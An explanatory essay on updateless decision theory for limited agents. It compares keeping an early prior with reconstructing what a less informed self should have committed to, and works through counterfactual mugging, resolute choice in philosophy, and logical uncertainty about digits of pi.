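# Two routes to updateless choice in limited agents: keeping an early prior, or reconstructing what a less informed self would have committed to

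## Choosing a policy before learning, and two ways for a limited agent to do it

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent does what would have looked best before it saw its current evidence. Under most other theories of choice, the agent first updates its probabilities on that evidence, then picks the act with the highest expected value. The two procedures agree in ordinary life, but they differ when someone can predict what the agent would do in situations that may never arise, and rewards or punishes it accordingly. Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 on LessWrong, the online forum where most of the discussion then took place.

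An ideal agent with unlimited time to think could compare every possible policy at the outset and adopt the best one. A real agent can't, because it starts out ignorant of much mathematics as well as of the world, and the thinking it does to choose a policy changes what it knows. It might fix its beliefs early and keep acting on them even after it learns more, or it might work out later what a less informed version of itself should have committed to. These two approaches can lead to different actions, and much of the theory's later history concerns this difference.

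### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case is from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest being who predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. After the toss, Omega explains these rules and tells you that the coin landed tails. You must then decide whether to pay.

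By your present information, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. Before the toss the sum comes out differently. Someone who would pay when asked can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and someone who would refuse can expect $0. Nesov closed off the easy ways out. Omega will never come back, so paying buys no reputation. The coin is deterministic, so you cannot console yourself with luckier copies of you in parallel worlds. Had you heard of the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party should you refuse, and signing would have been a good move. But you heard of it only after the coin had landed.

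Your *prior* is the set of probabilities you hold before taking particular evidence into account, here one half for each side of the coin. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what you have seen, here certainty of tails. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what you do for each thing you might observe, and its *ex ante value* is its expected value under the prior. Paying when asked has an ex ante value of $4,950, and refusing has an ex ante value of $0. *Dynamic consistency* is agreement with yourself over time. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* counts an agent as inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

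Both leading theories of choice fail that test here. In causal decision theory an agent weighs only what its act would bring about; in evidential decision theory it weighs what its act would be evidence for. Agents of both kinds refuse once they know the coin landed tails. Yet an evidential agent would gladly commit itself to paying at any time before it learned the result, at least if it takes its choice to be correlated with Omega's prediction. A causal agent would commit itself too, though only before Omega examined it, since after the examination nothing it does can affect the prediction. (An agent that suspects it may *be* the simulation inside Omega's head can reach the same answer as UDT by another road. The usual discussion sets that suspicion aside.)

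The same structure can arise without Omega, as in a card game that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws high, and her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. To follow this better policy, she has to accept a 25-cent loss that she could avoid when she draws a low card, in exchange for a smaller loss when she draws a high one.

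The costly act is sometimes a refusal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost a trading program $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases it only when quite sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, but if the program would refuse even then, the blackmailer does not release the virus.

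### Two versions of the theory

Write *o* for an observation, *a* for an action, *u* for utility, *p* for the prior and E_p for an expectation taken under it. The symbol π stands for a policy, so that π(*o*) is the action it assigns to *o*, and π* is the agent's own policy. An ordinary evidential agent that has seen *o* chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E_p[*u* | *o*, and I do *a*].

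Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in effect struck out the observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, who ask when an agent would want to keep its own method of choice, write the result, now called UDT 1.0, as

π*(*o*) = argmax over *a* of E_p[*u* | π*(*o*) = *a*],

where "argmax" picks out the action that makes the expression largest. The agent supposes that its response to *o* is *a*, and asks how well things go on average across every case the prior allows, including the cases in which it never sees *o*. In counterfactual mugging the heads branch therefore keeps its weight of one half, and the agent pays.

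Choosing without conditioning on an observation is separate from deciding what an act can influence, although the literature often combines the two. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them using a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if and only if a predictor expected you, on seeing the million, to take that box alone. Causal and evidential agents who see the million take both boxes. Under functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, you would leave the thousand. Functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in two ways. It chooses a decision rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed, and it treats logical connections between agents as if they were causes. MacDermott and colleagues show that the first difference is enough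 to change the choice in this puzzle, because an updateless version of causal decision theory would leave the thousand too.

UDT 1.0 has its own flaw, which Wei Dai noticed in 2010. It chooses each response separately, so it can miss the best combination. In an example from Demski and colleagues, you ask an agent to press a red or green button, erase its memory of the choice, then ask again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. Suppose its prior gives probability *g* to its pressing green on the other occasion, whatever it does on this one. Then the expected payment is 10*g* dollars for green and 5(1 − *g*) for red, so it presses red whenever *g* is below one third. If that holds on both occasions, it gets $5 instead of $10. The problem arises only because the agent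 can tell the two occasions apart. Otherwise it would be choosing a single response for both, and would press green.

The repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy in one go:

π* = argmax over π of E_p[*u* | π* = π].

The agent now compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and chooses the one worth $10. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a pseudonymous series on making the theory computable, compares the agent's possible selves to players in a game who all receive the same payoff. Such players can still settle on a worse outcome if none of them can improve it by changing only their own action. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing all their actions together.

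### What an updateless agent does with evidence

An updateless policy takes observations as inputs, so the action it prescribes can depend on what the agent sees. For example, it can prescribe an umbrella only when it rains. The name "updateless" is easy to misread, and one of Nesov's commenters took it to mean setting a policy once and then following it without regard to what you see.

Wei Dai's post gives an example with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each ball is drawn, an agent states the probability that it will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores the forecast. The agent never updates its beliefs. Instead, it chooses the function from past draws to forecasts that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might be drawn. That function is the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which gives 1/2 at the start, 4/9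 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated its beliefs after every draw would make the same forecasts.

The agreement has a simple explanation. Suppose that the chance of each observation does not depend on the policy, and that what follows an observation depends only on what the agent does there. Then the ex ante value of a policy splits into separate terms,

E_p[*u* | π] = Σ over *o* of *p*(*o*) × E_p[*u* | *o*, π(*o*)],

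and the agent can make the whole as large as possible by making each term as large as possible. Maximising one term is just what an updating agent does after seeing *o*. In most problems something like this holds, and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, accordingly notes that in normal problems the two principles give identical policies. In counterfactual mugging it fails, because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

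An updateless agent never changes the weights on the branches, so its choices depend heavily on what those weights were. Another of Nesov's commenters invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega, with his coin, otherwise. Being a payer is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) on average and being a refuser is worth $10,000*p*, so it is better to be a payer only if *p* is below about 0.33. If Omega then steps out and asks for $100, you know that No-mega was not in the box. An updateless agent still decides by the old value of *p*, so if it had set *p* at 0.4 for no good reason, it refuses.

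### What changes when the agent is limited

An ideal reasoner's old probabilities are as good as they could have been at the time. A *bounded agent* cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, so its old probabilities may be worse than they could have been. Asking such an agent to choose the best policy at the start creates more than one problem.

The most obvious difficulty is the size of the search. Take an agent that receives one of two signals each round and has two possible actions. Over three rounds it may have to act after any of seven histories of signals (counting the empty one), which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies. Over ten rounds there are 1,023 histories, and the number of policies has 308 digits. Diffractor, whose set-up this is, points out that no shortcut will help in general, because for any policy there is a possible world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every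 departure from it. A method that can run on a real machine has to assume that the world is more forgiving than that. Demski and colleagues make a related complaint about UDT 1.1, that capable agents cannot fix every response in one big computation and must do new work when a situation arises.

More computing power at the start would not be enough either, because an agent's initial beliefs are poor and leave out some possibilities altogether. According to *Embedded Agency*, doing what your earlier self would have committed to makes sense only if that self could foresee every possible situation. An agent whose prior already contains all possibilities meets this condition by construction, but one that can later think of new possibilities does not.

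The third problem is that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, so calculation can never tell it anything new. A bounded agent has *logical uncertainty*, meaning it is unsure of things that computation alone could settle, such as a distant digit of pi. Wei Dai's original proposal assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply reasonable beliefs about such matters, and left its workings as an open problem. But if an agent has logical uncertainty, the result of a calculation changes its probabilities much as an observation does. The agent still has to think, because it cannot compare policies without estimating their outcomes. If it thinks very little before choosing, it chooses badly, but if it thinks a great deal, it may learn the very fact it needed to be uncertain about in order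 to see the point of paying.

### Two routes

On the *fixed-prior route*, the agent starts from *p*₀, its actual beliefs at some early time, including any mistakes. It picks the policy that ranks highest under *p*₀, or the best one it can find in the time it has, and then follows that policy whatever it observes. It may use later reflection to carry out the policy, but never to re-rank the alternatives.

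On the *reconstruction route*, the agent waits until it must act, then uses its present understanding to construct *q*, the beliefs that a less informed self *should* have had. *q* includes the agent's later improvements in reasoning but omits the information that the less informed self is supposed to lack. This ignorance is artificial, since the agent knows what *q* leaves out. The agent finds the policy that ranks highest under *q* and takes the action which that policy prescribes for what the agent has actually observed.

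The second idea is nearly as old as the theory. A comment under Wei Dai's post suggests that a program should work out what its creator would have entered in a giant table of responses, given enough time and computing power to find the best entry for every input. The comment idealises the creator's reasoning, but the creator still doesn't know how the coin will land. The closest published statement of the contrast is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), which deals with agents that become aware of new possibilities. A "closed-minded" agent ignores the discovery and keeps its plan, while an "open-minded" one revises its prior and follows, roughly, "the policy they should have committed to at the outset", judged by what it is now aware of. The two routes as defined here are broader, since they also cover errors about possibilities the agent was aware of from the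 start.

A slip in arithmetic is enough to separate them. Let Omega throw two fair dice in place of the coin. If the total is seven, Omega gives $800 to anyone who would have paid $100 on any other total; on any other total, Omega asks for the $100. The agent, hurried, reasons early on that there are eleven possible totals, from two to twelve, and gives each a chance of 1/11. The ex ante value of paying is then

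(1/11) × $800 − (10/11) × $100 ≈ −$18,

and its policy is to refuse. Later it realises that the dice can fall in thirty-six equally likely ways and that six of them make seven. The correct figure is

(1/6) × $800 − (5/6) × $100 = $50.

Omega now announces a total of nine and asks for the money. An agent on the fixed-prior route refuses, because paying had an expected value of −$18 under the beliefs it actually had. An agent on the reconstruction route corrects the count, disregards the nine, and pays. An agent that simply updates on the nine also refuses, but because it sees a $100 loss with no offsetting gain.

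An agent that reconstructs does not always pay. Suppose the winning total is two and the prize is $2,000. The hurried count still gives a 1/11 chance of winning, which makes paying worth about $91. The correct chance is 1/36, which makes paying worth about −$42. The agent that keeps its early beliefs therefore pays, while the agent that reconstructs uses the correct chance and declines.

The example makes reconstruction look slightly better than it is, because the early count was obviously a mistake. It also assumes that the early self made no provision for mistakes. A policy can depend on the results of later thinking, just as it can depend on the weather, so an agent with some doubt about its arithmetic could have adopted the rule "recount before answering, and pay if the recount favours it". The two routes would then agree. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Looking for Recommendations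 RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* recommends something similar, in which the agent thinks for as long as is practical but decides as early as it sensibly can how it will use the conclusions. The routes give different answers when the early self made errors that it did not suspect or could not have described.

Each route also leaves the agent with a choice that its definition doesn't settle. An agent that keeps a fixed prior must choose the date to take it from. Very early beliefs are crude, while later ones may already include the fact that undermines the bargain, and waiting also puts the agent at a disadvantage when several parties are racing to commit first. Once the date is fixed, though, dynamic consistency follows easily, because nothing the agent learns afterwards can change its ranking of policies. An agent that reconstructs a prior must choose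 *q*, and has no such guarantee. Its *q* may change whenever its understanding improves, so it may later reject a commitment it had previously honoured.

An agent that takes the reconstruction route must decide which of its current knowledge to leave out. The early self knew neither the recount nor the total of nine, but the agent must use the recount and ignore the total. With dice this is easy enough, since the recount is arithmetic and the total is the outcome of an event. It is no longer easy if Omega bets on a digit of pi, as in logical counterfactual mugging, because the outcome is then also a matter of arithmetic.

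## From 1990: acting on an earlier self's plan in the philosophy of choice

Philosophers were arguing about whether to keep to an earlier plan well before Wei Dai proposed UDT. Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was the best one when you made it, even if you would now rather drop it. This literature mostly takes an agent's ability to calculate for granted, so it contains little about bounded agents. But it includes the main arguments for and against obeying an earlier self, and it raises the question of which earlier self to obey.

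### Three ways through a decision tree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses, who must sail past an island of sirens. At his first choice point, he can have the crew tie him to the mast, in which case the ship will carry him home somewhat humiliated, or he can sail free. If he sails free, he reaches a second choice point within earshot of the sirens, where he can stay on the island for good or sail home with his dignity intact. Before he sets out, he likes the dignified return best and the island least, but he knows he will want to stay once he hears the song.

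A *naive* chooser assumes that every path through the decision tree is open and starts along the best one. A naive Ulysses sails free, meaning to go home, and ends up on the island. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards, predicting what he will want at each later point and rejecting any plan he would not carry out, so a sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied up. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so a resolute Ulysses would sail free, hear the song and go home.

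That sounds like wishful thinking in Ulysses's case, because the sirens change what he wants, and defenders of resolute choice do not rely on his example. Counterfactual mugging is a better example for them, since the agent wants money throughout and only its information changes. Suppose that before Omega examines the agent, a lawyer offers, for $50, to make it impossible for the agent to refuse to pay. A naive agent turns the lawyer away, plans to pay, and then refuses after tails. Omega foresees this, so the agent gets nothing on heads either. A sophisticated agent predicts its own refusal and hires the lawyer, so it can expect $4,950 − $50 = $4,900. A resolute agent saves the fee, pays when asked, and can expect $4,950. Without a lawyer, the sophisticated agent can expect $0.

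### Why keep to a plan?

McClennen and others used resolute choice to defend people whose attitudes to risk break the rules of expected utility. Suppose you will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 35 to 100 win nothing. If you draw any of tickets 1 to 34, you may choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on the rest. Before the draw, many people would plan to gamble, because a 33% chance of $2,500 seems better than a 34% chance of $2,400. Once they learn that their ticket is among the first 34, though, the certain $2,400 may look better. A sophisticated chooser who foresees this has to give up the plan she likes best, while a resolute chooser can keep it. McClennen argues that the later self should cooperate because, in the cases where he recommends resolution, both selves do better by it.

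The standard objection is that a past plan gives no present reason. If you now prefer the certain $2,400, all things considered, it is hard to see what it would mean to choose the gamble. If you care about honouring your plans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and keeping the plan is what you now prefer. And if you are unable to depart from the plan, you have no real choice at the later point. The entry therefore sides with sophisticated choice.

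Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tries to answer this objection with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops ripen next week and her neighbour's a week later. Each would gain if they harvested together, but the neighbour will help only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has helped her, returning the favour would be work with no benefit to her. If she always decides by future consequences alone, she knows she won't return it. She therefore can't sincerely assure him that she will, and since she is a poor liar, she harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

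A critic could agree that the farmer should come to think this way but still call it useful irrationality, like adopting a false but profitable belief. Gauthier rejects the comparison because truth is a standard for beliefs however we form them, while there is no similar standard for single actions that would make the more profitable way of deliberating a mistake.

Gauthier does not want people to keep every promise, however. His test is whether, when the time comes to act, you expect keeping the promise to leave you better off than if you had never made it. By this test, the farmer should keep his promise, and so should a buyer who offers $100 for something worth that much to him and then realises that $50 would have been enough. Someone who rashly promised to meet a friend just before an important interview may cancel. Taken literally, the test also implies that an agent should not pay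 Omega, because once the coin has landed tails, an agent that had promised to pay would be $100 better off had it promised nothing. An updateless agent also keeps bargains that have turned out badly, which Gauthier's argument does not support.

You can also accept the objection and keep the behaviour. On what might be called *commitment theory*, paying Omega after tails is a way of cooperating with your past self, not a rational choice. You resolve once, as early as you can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to, and then keep that resolution, much as you might get up early because you decided to the night before. The recommended acts are the same as in an updateless theory, but there is no need to claim that you can influence the past.

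This has some appeal, because nearly everyone agrees that being able to bind yourself is useful. But it doesn't fully escape the Encyclopedia's argument. If you value loyalty to your past self, that value should already count among your present preferences, and if you don't, the resolution needs some psychological force of its own. Whether a commitment is good also depends on whose beliefs you judge it by, so you still have to decide whose to use and how far back the resolution reaches.

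### Does a theory recommend itself?

Brian Skyrms suggested in 1982 that we could ask whether a decision theory would recommend its own adoption. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes the question precise. A theory is *self-recommending*, given some beliefs and values, if the policies its followers would act on are among those it ranks highest. Failing this test does not always show a flaw in the theory. If you know how a coin landed but expect to forget before you can bet on it, you have good reason to want a policy that ignores your later judgement. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update in the standard way, keep the same values, and follow the theory reliably, which excludes Ulysses because his values change.

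Even so, both leading theories can fail. An evidential agent that sees the contents of both boxes in the transparent-box puzzle takes both, and so tends to leave with $1,000. Yet it would rank a policy of always taking one box higher, since people who do that tend to get $1 million. Causal decision theory fails when Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many slices, each half the size of the last. Each slice is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit, but if she accepts infinitely many slices she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the others, one more slice makes her better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had followed a policy of stopping after a hundred slices, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

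Sophisticated choice seems to fail in counterfactual mugging. A sophisticated agent never adopts a plan that it will later abandon, so it is consistent in that narrow sense. But suppose there is no lawyer and the agent can choose, before the toss, how it will make decisions. Remaining sophisticated is worth $0 and becoming resolute is worth $4,950, so it would rather be resolute. A defender can say that resolute choice was never available, just as a free and dignified return was never available to Ulysses. Whether a sophisticated agent would choose to remain sophisticated therefore depends on whether it can adopt a way of choosing as readily as it can hire a lawyer.

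Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that cases like Eve's show only how useful it is to be able to bind yourself, and don't count against standard theory. Meacham disagrees, because Eve would be in a different situation if she could bind herself, and a theory's success there doesn't make up for leading her to disaster in this one. He adds that some theories would keep her in Eden without any binding.

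### Whose initial beliefs?

Meacham's own example of such a theory, *cohesive decision theory*, tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Write c₀ for the agent's initial credences (its degrees of belief), u₀ for its initial utilities, and *w* for a way the world might be. The cohesive expected utility of a policy π is

CoEU(π) = Σ over *w* of c₀(*w* : π) × u₀(*w*),

where the colon leaves room for either a causal or an evidential reading. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and performs the act it prescribes for the agent's present beliefs, values and options. In form this is very close to UDT 1.1. Unlike the earlier philosophical proposals, it does not require the agent to have made a plan or to have any special strength of will.

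In a variant, Meacham uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial credences it now thinks it may have had. In the previous section's first dice game, paying was worth about −$18 by the hurried count and $50 by the correct one. Suppose c₀ means the agent's actual first credences, and the agent can't remember which count it started with. It then pays if it thinks the chance that it started with the hurried count is below about 73%.

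The proposal therefore depends on what c₀ is, which Meacham discusses in a long footnote. Meacham prefers *ur-priors*, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. The agent's actual first credences are another option, but choosing the first over, say, the last seems arbitrary. The footnote also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that c₀ might be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. McClennen had come close to the same issue in raising the possibility that what counts is what you would have resolved earlier if you had thought about it, even if you never did.

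The two routes differ here because the fixed-prior route takes c₀ from a real past self. Meacham prefers the credences an agent ought to have, which puts cohesive decision theory on the reconstruction route. He has no reason to dwell on this, since the agents in his paper have coherent probabilities from the start and make no arithmetic errors.

Several people had asked Meacham why it would be reasonable to be governed by initial credences rather than current ones. Meacham replies that this complaint begs the question if "reasonable" already means maximising expected utility by current credences. The theories then have to be compared by their verdicts on cases, and some of the verdicts are awkward for Meacham too. According to cohesive theory, an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking should go, even if she expects to give in once she is there, because the theory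 ranks policies on the assumption that she will stick to them. Meacham's reply may be fair, but it doesn't help anyone choose between sets of initial credences.

Loosely, the idea is to follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to from some position in which you knew less than you do now. The difficulty is in specifying that position. If you rewind your own beliefs, you have to decide whether to stop last week, in childhood or before you were born, and as a child you may have held a religion that you now reject. If you imagine a much wiser child instead, you have to decide what it still doesn't know. There may also be no actual moment to return to. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, you hear the rules only after the coin has landed, so you never knew the rules without also being in a position to learn the result. Your early beliefs can cover this case only if they gave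 some probability to a game of this kind.

### Drawing the veil by date

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gives a definite rule for what to ignore. Its theory, *policy-based causal decision theory*, treats an agent's policy as a physical thing with causes and effects. To evaluate an act, the agent asks what being the kind of agent that performs it in this problem would cause. Barnett argues that anyone who can choose an act in each problem has in effect chosen a policy, in reply to the objection that nobody chooses her own policy.

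A harder objection is that following the best overall plan can be foolish if you didn't do your part earlier. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, with $100 off if you registered last year. You can't remember whether you did, and you give it probability *p*. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. But joining now is worth

*p* × $50 − (1 − *p*) × $50 = $(100*p* − 50),

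so you should join only if *p* is at least one half. Barnett gets this answer by counting two policies as different only if they disagree about the present act. Your choice today then leaves open whether you registered.

In the other test case, which Derek Parfit took from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The robber may kill the whole family anyway to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him and he is less likely to record the number of the robber's car. Barnett holds that what the man does under the drug is rational because it belongs to the best plan. Barnett adds that even if the family somehow survived without the drug, a policy-based agent would still not record the number. This is in tension with the gym case. The robber, by assumption, can't read policies,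 so if the man never took the drug, being someone who records the number seems to do him no harm.

Barnett rejects ur-priors and, following Preston Greene, argues that in problems with predictors we need to reason from an earlier time but don't have to pretend to have less evidence. Barnett still has to decide which evidence to use, though. In the thesis's "Curious Benefactor" case, a version of counterfactual mugging with a $5 request and a $1 million prize, paying is worth −$5 if the agent treats the coin as having landed tails and $499,997.50 if it treats the coin as still random.

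Barnett's "veil of ignorance" covers everything the agent has observed that happened between the start of its policy and the act. The policy starts with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's way of deciding, which might be a program's source code, even if written on a napkin, or a collection of neurons in a person. The coin is tossed in that interval, so the agent ignores the result and pays.

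The thesis acknowledges that it has no compelling argument for paying in this case and relies instead on Parfit's hitchhiker problem, in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he can tell that you will reward him once you are home. A policy-based agent pays once it is safe, so it gets the lift. This is a good argument for ignoring some of what you know, but the hitchhiker has received something for her money. By Gauthier's test, she should pay, but someone who has just seen the coin land tails should not.

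Barnett's rule is closer to the reconstruction route than to the fixed-prior route, because it starts from the agent's current credences and removes particular observations. The rule is usefully definite, but its answer depends on when things happened. If the coin had fallen before anyone wrote the agent's source code, the agent would have to take tails as given and would refuse. The rule is less help with mathematical facts, such as a digit of pi, because they have no dates, even though an agent discovers them at particular times. Barnett's agents never have to learn such facts, because they have unlimited computing power.

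## 2009 to 2013: when the coin is a fact of mathematics

Within weeks of Wei Dai's proposal, Nesov replaced Omega's coin with a digit of pi. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009), Omega tells you it has just computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the even case.

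The payoffs and odds are the same as before. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) suggests that if someone asks you for a very distant digit of pi, you probably give each of the ten possible values a chance of about one in ten, even though nobody has proved that the digits are evenly spread in the long run. So before anyone does the calculation, a payer can again expect $4,950 and a refuser $0.

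But the branch in which Omega hands over $10,000 is now impossible, because no consistent description of the world gives pi an odd 10,000th digit. You could also have calculated the digit before Omega arrived, but no amount of thinking would have told you how a coin would land. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) weakens this contrast. If the universe is deterministic, the coin could not have landed differently either. With the coin you lack information, and two consistent worlds fit what you know, whereas with pi you lack processing power, and only one of the two worlds is consistent.

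A *counterpossible* is a supposition whose premise is logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs an account of counterpossibles.

### Calculating before you answer

Nesov was replying to an argument that you should let your own calculations change your mind, even if nothing Omega tells you does. Suppose your rule is to work out the digit and pay only if it is odd. If it is even, Omega asks for $100, and you do the calculation, refuse and lose nothing. If it is odd, Omega simulates you to find out whether you would have paid. The simulated you works out the digit, finds that it is odd and pays, so Omega gives you $10,000. Before you know the digit, the rule has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than if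 you always pay.

This assumes that the simulated agent does its arithmetic correctly. Nesov's Omega wants to know what you would do if the digit *were* even, so it changes the part of you that does the calculation. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, so an agent program that pays when its subroutine returns "true" for an odd digit will pay. But Omega changes that "true" to "false" and runs the edited program, which doesn't pay, so Omega keeps its $10,000.

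With even odds on the digit, the policies have these values in advance:

| Policy | Omega runs the agent unaltered | Omega alters the agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The argument for updating on your own arithmetic therefore works against only one of the two kinds of Omega. Wei Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the 10,001st digit were even. He asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone would calculate what happens when 0 is odd. He thought Omega's answer had to be more or less arbitrary, depending on the details of Omega's code. An agent that knew those details could rewrite itself so that Omega's edit gave the answer that earns the reward. Wei Dai concluded that if such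 problems count, no decision procedure would recommend keeping itself in all of them.

Nesov replied that everything the program knows about the digit comes from one procedure, so Omega can replace that procedure's output and still have a working program with no contradiction in it. The evenness of a small number affects far more of what the program knows, so changing it would be much harder, though Nesov thought the idea still made sense. This is a reasonable defence of the pi example, but it makes your reward depend on how your knowledge is organised. In a 2023 draft on logically updateless decisions, quoted by a commenter under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Martín Soto finds no principled way to pick out the part of a computation that Omega should change.

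An agent can also pay without treating the impossible branch as possible. Wei Dai pointed out that if Omega edits programs, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent is the edited copy. Paying costs $100 in the first case and brings in $10,000 in the second, so an agent that gives the two equal weight pays.

Ordinary doubt about your arithmetic gives a weaker reason. A participant in the later discussion suggests that you might simply be wrong in thinking the digit is even. If the chance of that is ε, paying is worth

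ε × $10,000 − (1 − ε) × $100,

which is positive only if ε is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. Someone who has checked the digit carefully should be more confident than that.

### An unreliable calculator

Nesov devised another puzzle to compare what you learn by thinking with what you learn by observing. A test asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for you to work out. You have no reason to favor either answer, but you have a calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It displays "even", so you write "even" on your test sheet. Omega then asks you to consider the possible world in which the calculator, given the same formula on the same occasion, displayed "odd". You must decide what Omega will write on the test sheet in that world. Should it write "even", since you are 99% sure that Q is even?

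The natural answer is yes, because Q is the same formula in both worlds and a calculator error can't change its parity. An updateless agent says no. It originally considered Q equally likely to be even or odd, which we can represent as 100 cases of each. The calculator displays "odd" in 1 of the even cases and 99 of the odd ones. If your instruction applies to every sheet where the display reads "odd", then "odd" is the right answer on 99 of those 100 sheets.

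However, half of these cases are impossible. If Q is even, it is odd in no possible world, whatever the calculator displays. The updateless agent counts such worlds anyway, just as it counts the world with the odd digit of pi. Even if its own method were wrong only once in a trillion times and its counterpart's calculator were wrong once in ten, it would still tell Omega to write whatever the counterpart's calculator displayed. On this analysis, even a proof that Q is even would not change its instruction.

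The puzzle is awkward for the reconstruction route because the agent's improved knowledge of arithmetic is itself an observation. In the dice game, the agent had to keep its improved arithmetic and leave out the observed total. Here, if the agent treats the display as a better understanding of Q, it should use the display to reconstruct its earlier beliefs and write "even" on both sheets. If it treats the display as news that the less informed self lacked, it should leave the display out and write "odd" on the second sheet.

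### Writing a program that will know the answer

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), by the LessWrong contributor cousin_it, makes the most direct argument for ignoring a calculation. In its example, an AI must write a program, P, that will face logical counterfactual mugging. The AI can't work out the millionth digit of pi, but P will have enough computing power to do so. The AI receives whatever P wins and bears whatever P loses.

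The AI's only relevant decision is whether P pays when asked. If P pays, the AI has in effect accepted a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half should take the bet, so it should write a program that pays. P must then pay even if it finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

An agent's later self is much like a program it has written. Cousin_it argues that an agent that wants to agree with itself over time seems to need an unchanging *logical prior*, a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that the agent keeps even after ruling some of those possibilities out. Cousin_it found this startling because it means accepting bargains on behalf of copies of yourself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

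Nesov's first reply was that the AI could write a program that calculates the digit and acts on the result. Another commenter pointed out that this makes no difference, because Omega asks for money only if the digit has the losing parity, so P can already infer from being asked what the calculation would show. Nesov accepted this but concluded that P should refuse. He argued that the possible worlds you turn out not to be in keep their value after a coin toss, but learning a mathematical fact shows you that some of them never existed, so nothing you do for them has any value. Cousin_it briefly thought this reply defeated the argument, then decided that it didn't.

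I think cousin_it was right about what the AI should want, because when it writes P it can't tell which worlds are impossible. Nesov's point is about what P should do once it knows, and that dispute is much the same as the older one about resolute choice. The AI's good reason to build a program that pays doesn't necessarily give the program itself a reason to pay.

A different objection is that the bet is undefined if the digit is odd, because it depends on what P would have done after *verifying* that the digit was even. From that false premise, you can prove both that P pays and that it doesn't. Cousin_it proposed that Omega should believe whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. If "if the digit is even, P pays" takes far fewer steps to prove than "if the digit is even, P doesn't pay", Omega should expect P to pay.

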